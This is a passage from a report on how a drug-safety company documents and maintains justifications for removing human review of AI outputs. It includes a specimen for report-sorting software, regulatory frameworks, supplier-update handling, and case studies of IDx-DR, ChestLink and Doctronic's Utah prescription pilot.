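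The grid works well as an index. In the row for human oversight, the company considers a strategy, defines it, refines it, puts it into practice and then adjusts it. No cell covers the absence of review, so the company should cite the justification in the sign-off cell. The grid places the approval of risk mitigation strategies after deployment, but the company should approve measures that replace a reviewer before deployment, because they have to work from the first day. Elsewhere in its report, CIOMS requires sign-off before deployment, so the grid's timing may just be loose drafting.

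#### Oregon's form

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page document for state government users of AI, assumes that a person reviews the output. It requires a description of what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional, and for many uses an existing step such as signing off a document or closing a ticket is enough. Higher-risk uses need more detail on risks and safeguards.

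For repetitive work such as text recognition, Oregon accepts that checking a sample may count as sufficient human review. If an agency scans 50,000 pages and someone checks 500, the other 49,500 are unreviewed, but the agency would record the whole batch as reviewed. Even if the sampling is adequate, someone who later finds a wrong figure on page 31,000 would be misled into thinking a person had checked that page.

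Oregon also says that reviewers should be able to say honestly, before releasing an output, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Anyone who signs an oversight justification could apply the same test.

### A specimen for the sorting software

This sample justification uses the example of 100,000 reports a year, with invented dates and test results. It covers removing human review only for established products, because there is only weak evidence that the confidence threshold works for new ones. The company's overall limit is 160 missed serious reports. Of these, 35 are allotted to new products and five to clinical trials, which leaves 120 for established products.

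| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The model labels safety reports in English, French and Portuguese as serious or non-serious. Nobody checks its "serious" labels (about 19,600 a year), or its "non-serious" labels for established products above the confidence threshold (about 58,000 a year). |
| Exclusions | Specialists read every "non-serious" label for new products and clinical trials, and every document that fails the input check. |
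| Reason | The change frees about 4,100 specialist hours a year for the medical assessment of new products. |
| Legal basis | The AI Act's oversight rule does not apply, because drug safety is outside Annex III and the model is not a medical device. The label is not a significant decision about the patient under GDPR Article 22. Legal opinion: 9 January 2026. |
| Human baseline | In normal work during 2025, at five minutes a report, specialists caught 18 of 36 errors planted among established products (50%; 95% interval 34–66%). |
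| Risk and limit | The model misses 1.5% of serious reports on established products (English 1.4%, French 1.6%, Portuguese 2.0%), or 240 a year. The present process leaves 120, which is the limit. Limit approved: 12 January 2026. Tests began: 2 February 2026. |
| Measures and tests | The threshold sent 140 of 200 known misses to a specialist. Specialists caught 48 of 60 errors planted in that queue. A keyword rule caught 30 of 60 errors that had escaped both. The automatic stop worked in five trials out of five. |
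| Residual risk | We expect 53 missed reports a year, or 81 at the high estimate of the model's miss rate. If every measure also does worse than expected, 127 would remain, which is over the limit. The sample below would reveal this within a year about nine times in ten. Most misses would delay reports of known side effects. |
| Return of review | Specialists resume reading all "non-serious" labels the next working day if a yearly random sample of 8,480 unreviewed labels contains more than eight misses, if two of those misses concern the same product and reaction, or if specialists correct nine or more labels in their queue in a week. Three trained specialists remain available. |
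| Approvals | Legal affairs: legal basis. Quality assurance: baseline and tests. Head of drug safety: all other parts and the overall risk. Date: 14 September 2026. Expires after one year. |

The sampling plan allows eight misses instead of the ten allowed in the plan for all products, because the limit for the unreviewed labels is now slightly tighter. In the entry on residual risk, the company acknowledges that the process could exceed its limit. Some managers would want to delete that sentence, but it explains why the company pays for such a large sample.

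### A weak version and its faults

A company could also write this about the same software:

> The AI model labels safety reports with 99.6% accuracy. Manual review is no longer cost-effective and will end on 1 October, which will save 6,700 hours a year. Dr Hansen remains responsible for oversight and can override any label. A confidence threshold, a keyword rule and an automatic stop keep the remaining risk low. The Head of Safety Automation has approved this justification.

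Every sentence except the one about remaining risk could be true, and the system's owner is the only person who has approved it.

The text gives cost as the only reason for ending the review. A company may take cost into account, but it would save the same 6,700 hours whether the specialists caught 10% of the model's errors or 90%. The text doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, or that any result would have led the company to keep the review.

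The accuracy figure is correct, since 400 errors in 100,000 reports is an error rate of 0.4%. But a program that labelled every report non-serious would be 80% accurate, because only a fifth of the reports are serious. Overall accuracy can also stay high when the model performs badly on a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 of the reports are in Portuguese, 200 of these are serious, and the model begins to miss half of the serious ones. Its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, to 99.5%.

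Dr Hansen has the authority to override labels, but apparently none of her tasks would lead her to look at any. Reading all the "non-serious" labels, about 320 per working day, would take her 27 hours. AEPD suggests judging a reviewer's involvement by their authority, training, independence and means, including enough time for each decision. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a real case in which advisers could formally override a system's classifications but were often unable to intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation.

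Naming a reviewer who reviews nothing is worse than naming nobody, because colleagues and inspectors may rely on a check that does not take place. The company should either give Dr Hansen a defined job, such as reading the random sample, or remove her name.

The three measures may be sensible, but the text gives no test results for them. The threshold might send 70% of the model's misses to a specialist, or only 7%. Reports below the threshold may go unread once manual review ends. An automatic stop that nobody has triggered before might alert someone who has left the company. Until the company has tested the measures, it should assume they catch nothing, which leaves 400 missed reports a year against a limit of 160.

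## Fitting the justification into the quality system

The specimen justification for the sorting software expires after a year, but it could become wrong much sooner. The supplier might replace the model, the sales team might launch a product in a new country, or the IT department might switch off the keyword rule during an upgrade. None of them would think to check a justification kept in a drug-safety project folder. A quality system already has procedures that bring changes, faults and reviews to the people responsible for a process, so the justification belongs there, with a document number, an owner and a review date. The client with the deviation tool began to require a formal change for each new site only after the tool had underrated one site's deviations.

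### Which frameworks apply and which are binding

| Framework | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICH Q10 | Medicines makers | Final since 2008 | No |
| EU GMP Annex 11 and Chapter 4 | Makers of human medicines | 2011 versions in use, revisions in draft | Inspectors apply the 2011 versions; the drafts have no force |
| Pharmacovigilance system master file | Companies with a medicine authorised in the EU | In force | Yes |
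| FDA guidance on computer software assurance | Device makers' production and quality software | Final since September 2025 | No |
| ISO 13485, adopted by an FDA rule | Makers of medical devices | FDA rule in force since 2 February 2026 | Yes in the US |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, from those dates |
| Draft standard prEN 18286 | The same providers | Public comment began in October 2025 | No |
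| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that uses or supplies AI | Published in 2023 | No |

ICH Q10 describes a quality system for medicine manufacturers with four main elements: monitoring of processes and products, corrective and preventive action, change management, and management review. The parts that go beyond existing manufacturing rules are optional. Arnold & Porter still tre
s Q10, together with the risk guideline Q9, as the "operational backbone" for AI in manufacturing, because companies and inspectors already know how to use both.

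The EU drafts are more detailed, but their timetable is uncertain. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the end of 2026 for Chapter 4, Annex 11 and Annex 22. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the reviewers had finished with the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but still had about 2,900 to examine on Annex 11. The provisions on keeping a model under control could also change. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave its longest slot, 75 minutes, to validation and lifecycle management.

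Makers of animal medicines already have firmer rules. Mondaq reports that EU regulations changed "should" to "shall" in much of the guidance for these companies on 16 July 2026, and that one annex covers computerised systems.

The manufacturing texts apply to the sorting software only by analogy, but the pharmacovigilance system master file applies directly. In this file, a company describes its whole safety system, including what each computer system does, who is responsible for it and whether it is fit for purpose. The entry for the sorting software should cite the justification, because a description that did not mention the lack of human review would mislead an inspector.

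Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have a documented quality system with procedures for modifications, testing, monitoring after sale and incident reports. A company that already has a quality system under product law, such as a device maker, may add these procedures to it. The draft standard prEN 18286 would give providers a way to show that they comply, but only once the Commission has cited the final version in the EU's Official Journal. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI, does not prove compliance with Article 17.

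### Validation and change control

Validation is the documented proof that a system does what the company needs it to do. Under PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the draft revision, a computerised system that replaces a manual operation must not increase "the overall risk of the process". This is broader than the "no decrease" clause in Annex 22, which concerns a model's test scores. A model could match the reviewers' accuracy and still raise the overall risk if nobody notices any longer when a form changes. (The two drafts do not quite fit together yet, because Annex 22 cites clause 2.7 of Annex 11 for this principle and clause 2.7 is about security.)

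The draft also allows a company to start using a system with failed or unfinished tests if it documents why the gaps cannot affect patients, product quality or data. A company should not use this option for a measure that replaces a reviewer. For example, leaving the keyword rule untested would affect patients directly.

ISO 13485 requires a device maker to validate the software in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software "or its application". Removing a reviewer counts as a change in application. The FDA's guidance on software assurance recommends that a device maker identify the intended use, judge whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, choose tests to match and keep a suitable record. A device maker can justify lighter testing if it verifies all outputs of the process in some other way, but it loses that justification if it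 stops verifying them.

Companies use change control to assess, approve and record changes before making them. The simplest way to connect it to the justification is to add one question to the change form: "Does this affect an output that nobody reviews?" The question has to be on every department's form, because a new reporting form on the company's website or a new word list in the translation tool may affect such an output. Q10 also recommends checking after a change whether it achieved its aim and did no harm.

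Some changes are made without anyone filling in the form. PIC/S would therefore have manufacturers put a tested model under configuration control, with measures that detect unauthorised changes. For the sorting software, a daily check of the model's version number against the approved one would be a start, though it detects a change only if the supplier also updates the number.

### Deviations, corrective action and training

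When someone discovers that the software marked a serious report as non-serious, the company should record the error as a deviation, even though the justification predicted such errors. The draft Annex 11 would have manufacturers investigate the root cause of significant deviations and verify that the corrective action worked. The investigator should also find out which measure could have caught the error and whether the database contains similar reports. These findings may change the figures in the justification, so the justification's owner needs a copy of every investigation.

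The number of deviations is an unreliable indicator because it falls when reviewers stop reading, whether or not the software has improved. In the specimen, readers should find about five misses a year in a random sample of 8,480 unreviewed labels. The chance of finding none through luck alone is only about 1 in 200. If they find none, they have more likely stopped reading carefully, or the software has improved beyond its measured performance.

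Training has to include people who never use the software, such as the physician who assesses cases later and the change coordinators, who need to recognise updates that affect the model. IFPMA recommends training for those who supervise AI and wants their responsibility firmly embedded in their role. This also matters for specialists who supervise only occasionally.

### Supplier agreements

A supplier can unintentionally invalidate a justification. Scilife, a vendor of quality software, gives the example of a vision system that has inspected vials reliably for a year when a routine update replaces its detection model. The screen looks the same, but the manufacturer never validated the new model. Scilife notes that the current Annex 11 already requires such a change to be controlled.

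The manufacturer can control the change only if it knows about it. The draft revision of Annex 11 would therefore require the manufacturer's contract with a service provider to set out how new versions are released and whether the manufacturer can test them first. ISO 13485 requires device makers, where applicable, to have suppliers agree in writing to announce changes before making them.

For unreviewed outputs, a useful contract would include:

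- at least six weeks' notice of any change to the model, its training data or its settings
- a test copy of the new version
- a version number on every output
- the right to stay on the old version for a limited time
- separate delivery of security patches and model updates

The last item resolves a conflict within the draft Annex 11. PIC/S wants companies to install patches for critical security flaws promptly, perhaps immediately, but also to revalidate after a significant change. If the supplier delivers a patch and a new model together, the company must either delay the patch or run an untested model. By restoring human review the same day, it could install both immediately.

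A small company may not get these terms from a large supplier, particularly for a general-purpose model that the supplier updates or retires on its own schedule. The company can run its own copy of the model if the licence allows this. Otherwise it should treat each unannounced version as untested, and keep its human reviewers if the supplier often changes the model without notice.

### Periodic review, management review and inspection

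Change control examines changes one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several small ones. Suppose that over a year the share of the model's misses that fall below the confidence threshold drops from 70% to 65%, the specialists catch 75% of these instead of 80%, and the keyword rule catches 45% of the remaining misses instead of 50%. Any one of these changes would raise the expected misses for established products from 53 to about 58. Together they would raise them to 68. Under the draft Annex 11, periodic reviews would assess the combined effect of multiple changes, including those in other systems. They would also search for undocumented changes, follow up on earlier incidents and supplier contracts, and consider new regulations.

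Many companies would have to change how they conduct periodic reviews. *Draft Annex 11 Section 14*, a post on a quality practitioner's blog, reports that some reviews only confirm that the system still runs and update a few procedures. For an oversight justification, the reviewer should recalculate the residual risk with the past year's figures and compare it with the approved limit. An annual review would suit the sorting software, with an additional review three months after the first approval because the company has no experience of running the software without human reviewers.

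In management review, senior managers examine whether the quality system works. Under PIC/S's draft *Chapter 4*, on documentation, a company would regularly check whether its measures against data risks still work and would periodically report the residual risks to management. For the sorting software, half a page is enough to report the number of misses found against the number allowed, how often and how quickly people restored the review, any overdue tests, and how many trained specialists remain. Managers need the last figure most, because they decide whether to replace a specialist who leaves.

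Arnold & Porter expect inspectors to ask which decisions the AI influences, how the company matched its effort to the risk, and who has authority over changes to the model. In the EU, a company must hand over its pharmacovigilance system master file within seven days of a request, which is too little time to write a missing justification. The draft Annex 11 would also require a manufacturer to be able to explain a supplier's test documents at its own site. In the US, FDA inspectors may now read device makers' management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, because the rule that adopted ISO 13485 ended the exemption for these records. A company would struggle to explain a management review that recorded "automation on track" in a month when the misses exceeded the limit.

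### Events that suspend the justification

Certain events should suspend the justification automatically, without a meeting, because the people at the meeting might be under pressure to keep the process running. These triggers would suit the sorting software:

| Event | Trigger | Labels that people read again |
|---|---|---|
| New site or population | First report from a country, language or product group outside the intended use | All from that group |
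| Model or supplier update | Any change to the model or its settings | All "non-serious" labels |
| Drift | Specialists correct nine or more labels in a week, or expected misses exceed the limit | The affected group, or all if the cause is unknown |
| Serious missed case | A missed death from an unknown side effect, or two misses for the same product and reaction | All for that product, until someone finds the cause |
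| Failed measure | The keyword rule or automatic stop is off or fails its test | All that relied on the measure |

In the specimen, the company accepts about 53 misses a year, roughly one a week. Suspending the justification after every miss would mean suspending it each time the checks found a miss the company had already accepted. The trigger for suspension should therefore be a case that the company did not expect in its risk assessment, or one that suggests a cluster.

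Setting a limit for drift is harder. PIC/S would have manufacturers define metrics for drift in the input data but do not specify which. One common choice is the population stability index, which compares the share of each group in the test data (e) with its share today (a):

index = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose reports on established products were 70% English, 20% French and 10% Portuguese in the test, and the shares later become 55%, 20% and 25%. The index is then 0.17, which is a moderate shift by a common rule of thumb (0.1 to 0.25). But the model misses only slightly more Portuguese reports than English ones, so its misses would rise from 240 a year to about 254. A much smaller shift could be dangerous if it came from a form the model can't read. The index is useful as a warning to look more closely, but the limit for bringing back the reviewers should depend on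 the expected number of misses.

### Who brings the reviewers back

It should be easier to restore a review than to remove it. The head of the review team should be able to restore it at once, without permission from the system's owner. Removing the review again should require the same approvals as the original justification. If the company makes both decisions equally hard, people will hesitate to report problems.

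An alarm also needs someone to receive it. The draft Annex 11 would require manufacturers to justify alarm limits, restrict who may change them, and log who acknowledged each critical alarm, when and why. Manufacturers would also have to review the logs periodically to check whether people responded in time. Even outside manufacturing, these requirements are a good model for the automatic stop, whose alarm might otherwise go to a shared mailbox that nobody is checking during a holiday.

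In the specimen, resuming human review of all the "non-serious" labels that now go unreviewed would mean reading about 1,100 labels a week. This would take 93 hours, so the company keeps three specialists on standby. They otherwise work on the medical assessment of new products, and the company removed the review to give them time for it. A long suspension therefore delays other safety work, and the plan should specify which.

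Restoring the review protects only future reports, so the company also has to decide how far back to read. The safest starting point is the last date on which a check showed the process was within its limit. If that was four weeks ago, the specialists have about 4,500 old labels to read, or some 370 hours of work. They should start with reports less than 15 days old, because the company can still meet the 15-day deadline for submitting serious ones to the EU's database.

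People lose the ability to review if they never do it. EU rules on pharmacovigilance require a company to have enough competent and trained staff but do not specify how often they must practise. In the specimen, specialists still read every "non-serious" label for new products and clinical trials, and the company could rotate all three standby specialists through this work. It could also hold an unannounced exercise twice a year in which they take over all labels for a day. The company should record how long it takes for the first specialist to start reading and what share of planted errors the specialists catch. If that share falls well below the measured baseline, the company no longer has the fallback it promised in the justification.

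### A supplier update from notice to decision

This hypothetical sequence continues the specimen, which the company approved in September 2026. The supplier runs the sorting model as an online service and gives all customers the same version, so the company cannot stay on the old one.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The supplier announces a new model version for 12 April, giving the agreed six weeks' notice. |
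| 3 March | The system's owner opens a change. Quality assurance decides that the company must repeat the tests. |
| 8 March | The head of drug safety approves the test plan and a separate limit for each language. |
| 15 March – 9 April | The statistician runs the test copy on reports with known labels. The standby specialists do a refresher with practice cases. |
| 12 April | The supplier switches versions. Specialists read every "non-serious" label from that morning. |
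| 12 April – 28 May | A coordinator plants errors in the specialists' work. The team tests the threshold, keyword rule and automatic stop with the new version. |
| 14 June | The head of drug safety decides whether the review may end again. |

Before switching to the new version, the company can test the model but not all of the measures. The new version may be uncertain about different reports than the old one, so nobody knows how well the specialists will handle its low-confidence queue until they work with it. Planting errors at a realistic rate also takes weeks.

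The new version misses 1.2% of serious reports on established products, down from 1.5%. On that figure alone, the company would probably have approved it. The results by language, as misses per year, are less comforting:

| Language | Old model | New model | Left after all measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 157 | 90 | 20 | 78 |
| French | 51 | 32 | 7 | 26 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 64 | 24 | 16 |
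| All | 240 | 186 | 51 | 120 |

The limits match the level of misses that remained after specialists read every label from the old model and caught half of its errors. In English and French, the measures work as before. In Portuguese, the model misses twice as many reports. It missed 20 of 500 serious reports in the test, and its confidence was below the threshold for only six of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few misses, but the company had decided in advance that uncertainty would count against removing the review.

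On 14 June the head of drug safety again approves going without review for English and French but refuses it for Portuguese. Specialists continue to check every "non-serious" label in Portuguese, which takes about 480 hours a year more than checking only the labels the threshold would send them. With the keyword rule still running, this leaves about 16 misses, barely within the limit. If it had left 25, restoring the review would not have been enough, and the specialists would have had to label Portuguese reports themselves until the supplier improved the model.

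The company then updates the justification, the system's entry in the master file and the specialists' instructions. It keeps the refused part on record so that the next project manager does not propose it again.

If the company had received no notice of the update and had discovered the new version five weeks after the switch, about 5,600 labels would already have taken effect without review. The company could still have used the version number on each label to find the ones it needed to read.

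### Whether the upkeep costs more than the reviewer

A manager may object, with some reason, that the company has replaced a simple job with an elaborate one. The specimen saves about 4,100 specialist hours a year after subtracting the time spent on the yearly sample. The update in 2027 took nine weeks of restored review, or about 840 hours. If testing and paperwork took another 400 hours, and exercises, periodic reviews and investigations take 300 hours a year, the company still saves about 2,600 hours in a year with one update. With three such updates it saves almost nothing, and with four it spends more hours than it would have by keeping the reviewers.

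The company's size matters even more. A company with a tenth of the reports has only about 5,800 of these labels a year, too few to draw the sample of 8,480. A full review would take about 480 hours a year, and a single round of retesting could take most of that time.

The usual argument is that effort should be proportionate to risk, and nearly all the frameworks support it. The draft Chapter 4 would have companies match the depth of their risk management to the danger to product quality and patients. Article 17 of the AI Act takes the size of the provider into account. IFPMA wants companies and regulators to use existing rules first and add requirements only for hazards those rules do not cover. A document-filing tool, for example, might need only a yearly check and no standby staff.

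The sorting software needs more thorough checks than that, but the company can still reduce the work that updates require. It can keep a standing test set and an approved protocol, so that the statistician can start on the day the test copy arrives. It can negotiate for two model updates a year instead of four. If an update changes only the colour of a button, the company can record why it needs no retest. Someone other than the system's owner should confirm that reason, since rating an update "low risk" also avoids work.

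A reviewer can also cost more than her salary, because a manufacturer may have to monitor her training and consistency under the draft Annex 22. Comparing the full cost of a justification with her salary alone therefore makes the justification look too expensive. If maintaining the justification still costs more when all the reviewer's costs are counted, the company should keep the reviewer. It should not remove her and then save money on the retests, because the residual risk in the justification depends on them.

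## Three medical systems allowed to act without a clinician's review

The sorting software in the earlier sections is hypothetical, but regulators have allowed some medical systems to work without a clinician checking each result. IDx-DR tests people with diabetes for eye disease, ChestLink reports chest X-rays it classifies as normal, and Doctronic's software renews prescriptions in Utah. The evidence for them varies widely. IDx-DR had to meet thresholds set before its trial, many of the figures for ChestLink come from its maker, and doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal when Utah published its first results.

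### IDx-DR: a test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic test for it without an eye specialist. Staff photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images, which no clinician has to interpret. If the images are good enough, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see a specialist, or that it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

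The FDA authorised the system in 2018 for a narrow group, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Artificial intelligence the new eye doctor* describes as adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

The decision rested on a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. Abràmoff and Lavin, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report these results:

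| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the software detects | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | Above 85% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the software clears | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | Above 82.5% |
| Imageability: share of patients with usable images | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) | |

The Hospitalist gives slightly different figures from the FDA's review, 87.4% for sensitivity and 89.5% for specificity. The software passed on either set of figures, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts below 85%, so the trial does not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above that limit. Under the cautious rule from the risk assessment, a company would have needed a larger trial or a lower limit.

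Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, and a fifth of those with usable images have the disease:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| No result, because the images are unusable | 39 |
| Has the disease and gets a referral | 167 |
| Does not have it but gets a referral | 72 |
| Does not have it and comes back in 12 months | 697 |
| Has the disease but comes back in 12 months | 25 |

A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so the 72 false alarms take time and cause some worry. The 25 missed patients may go a year without treatment. The next test may catch them, although the software could miss the same patient again for the same reason.

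The seriousness of those 25 misses depends on what would have happened without the software. If most of the 1,000 patients would have skipped their eye examination, the clinic has found 167 people who might otherwise have learned of the disease too late. If all 1,000 would have seen a specialist, the software has to be compared with the specialist, and 25 misses look much worse. The justification for the same product can therefore be strong in one clinic and weak in another.

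Imageability matters because a system could look accurate by refusing every difficult image. In Medicine Iowa, Michael Abràmoff, who developed IDx-DR, argues that this measure becomes very important once no human oversees the diagnosis. In the example, 39 patients still need someone else to examine them. A clinic with a dirty lens or an untrained photographer would have more such patients, so it should track its own share instead of relying on the trial's figure.

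The FDA created a new device type for IDx-DR (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, 2018) and put it in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Devices of this type must meet special controls, which are requirements written for that type alone. The regulation, as Innolitics reprints it, requires the maker to test the software on the basis of a comprehensive hazard analysis. The label must describe the patients and clinical setting used in testing, so a clinic can check whether its own patients are similar. Innolitics reports that for a later version, the maker also gave the FDA a protocol for limiting the risk of changes to the algorithm.

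By authorising the device, the FDA accepted that it would miss about one in eight patients with the disease. Each clinic that uses the device accepts the same risk for its own patients, and must make sure that the people it refers see a specialist.

### ChestLink: reports on normal chest X-rays

ChestLink looks for chest X-rays with no abnormalities and writes their final reports without a radiologist. All other images go to a radiologist as before. ChestLink was developed by Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that has belonged to the imaging company Sectra since April 2026, according to Sectra's product page *Oxipit*.

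The software labels each image "high-confidence normal" or "not high-confidence normal", and an image that is probably normal but slightly odd goes into the second group. In AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, Oxipit describes its target as X-rays that would appear normal to any radiologist. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives the subjectivity of radiologists as one reason for reporting only on healthy patients. A report is easier to automate when nearly all radiologists would agree on it.

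Oxipit (2022) announced that, in a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, ChestLink identified normal images with a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, and missed no critical findings. These figures only make sense if the sensitivity refers to abnormal images, of which the software held back 99.8% for a radiologist, and the specificity to normal ones, of which it reported 36.4% by itself. Taken literally, the announcement would mean that the software passed nearly two thirds of the abnormal images as normal. On this reading, the high threshold left radiologists to report nearly two thirds of the normal images.

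If a fifth of the 10,000 images had been abnormal, ChestLink would have reported 2,912 of the 8,000 normal images and missed four of the 2,000 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still have read 71% of all the images, including more than 5,000 normal ones. A lower threshold would leave them fewer images to read, but more abnormal images would be reported as normal.

The absence of critical misses is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many critical findings there were. If there were 300, missing none would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. The announcement also comes from the company and describes a preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

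Before certification, ChestLink ran under supervision for more than a year at several sites and processed over 500,000 images. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* reports that ChestLink could handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The company claimed that the system had 99% sensitivity and made no clinically relevant errors in these pilots. This claim depends on the accuracy of the radiologists who checked the images, because an abnormality they also missed would count as a correct "normal" report.

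Researchers in Copenhagen used a better method, described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. They collected X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals and had two specialist radiologists read each one without seeing the software's result, so the software couldn't influence the readings they judged it against. A third radiologist settled disagreements.

ChestLink received EU certification in March 2022 as a Class IIb device, the EU's second-highest risk class. Oxipit calls this the first certificate for a fully autonomous imaging application. But the certificate wording it quotes, "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", would also fit software that helps a radiologist. A hospital should therefore base its justification on the intended use in the product's instructions, not on the certificate alone.

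The certificate allows a hospital to buy the software, but the hospital must still decide whether its radiologists will stop reading some of the images. A missed tumour could go untreated until the patient has symptoms or another scan. ChestLink provides a daily summary of the cases it has reported, from which the hospital could draw a random sample for radiologists to read. The hospital would also need its own rule for when to stop using the software without review, such as after one missed critical finding in the sample.

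### Doctronic: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a telehealth company. The signed text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), runs for 12 months and can be extended once for up to a year. It lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new medicine or change a treatment.

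A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that holds data on dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy.

Otherwise the AI refers the case to a doctor, for example when the records show a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can also refer a renewal to a doctor.

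The agreement removes the doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press reports differ from the signed text. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

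#### The missing pass mark

The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure before each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required figures. The state requires only "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

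Utah was more precise in a later agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first phase. This is still a modest standard of proof, because four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4%.

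The number of patients is also small for so many medicines. Doctronic's list has 192 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per entry. Most will probably need common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, so some less common medicines could reach the third phase before a doctor has reviewed any of their renewals.

Sampling in the third phase would then be a weak way to find errors. If ten of 1,000 renewals in a month were wrong, a 5% sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

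#### The first results

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. For 1,000 requests, the reported percentages would mean:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
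| Neither doctor agreed with renewal on the information available | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor found this appropriate | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

From the third phase onwards, most of the 22 renewals that neither doctor agreed with would go to patients without review. They would not necessarily cause harm. Earlier in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that robust evidence of benefits was not yet available.

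The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a summary for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but the method of comparison favours the AI. A second doctor looked at a renewal only if the first had objected, so a case that the first doctor approved too quickly counted as a success. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

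The 91% agreement also doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the doctors catch. Doctronic could measure this by planting unsuitable renewals, such as one for a patient whose kidney function has recently declined.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that it referred too cautiously. The agreement also provides for regular updates based on clinical outcomes, but it does not restart the review phases after a change. Doctors could therefore check 250 patients under one version of the software, and later patients could get a more permissive one. In a quality system, change control would require a new test before the new version was used.

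#### Criticism and the state's response

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the concern about the first phase but not the later phases, when the doctor no longer approves renewals beforehand.

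Critics also pointed out that the AI usually has no access to a patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that these records matter most for chronic diseases, the pilot's main target. But it decided not to require them, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they decline.

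The memorandum argues that compulsory records would add little safety, because the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and up-to-date laboratory values for those on three medicines that prevent blood clots. All four were on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others, so the criticism improved the pilot. The changes also suggest that the original list was too broad to support the state's argument.

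The memorandum's comparison with current practice is more persuasive. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. An AI that asks eight sets of questions might well do better than a busy doctor. However, the memorandum acknowledges that data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody has shown that the AI does better.

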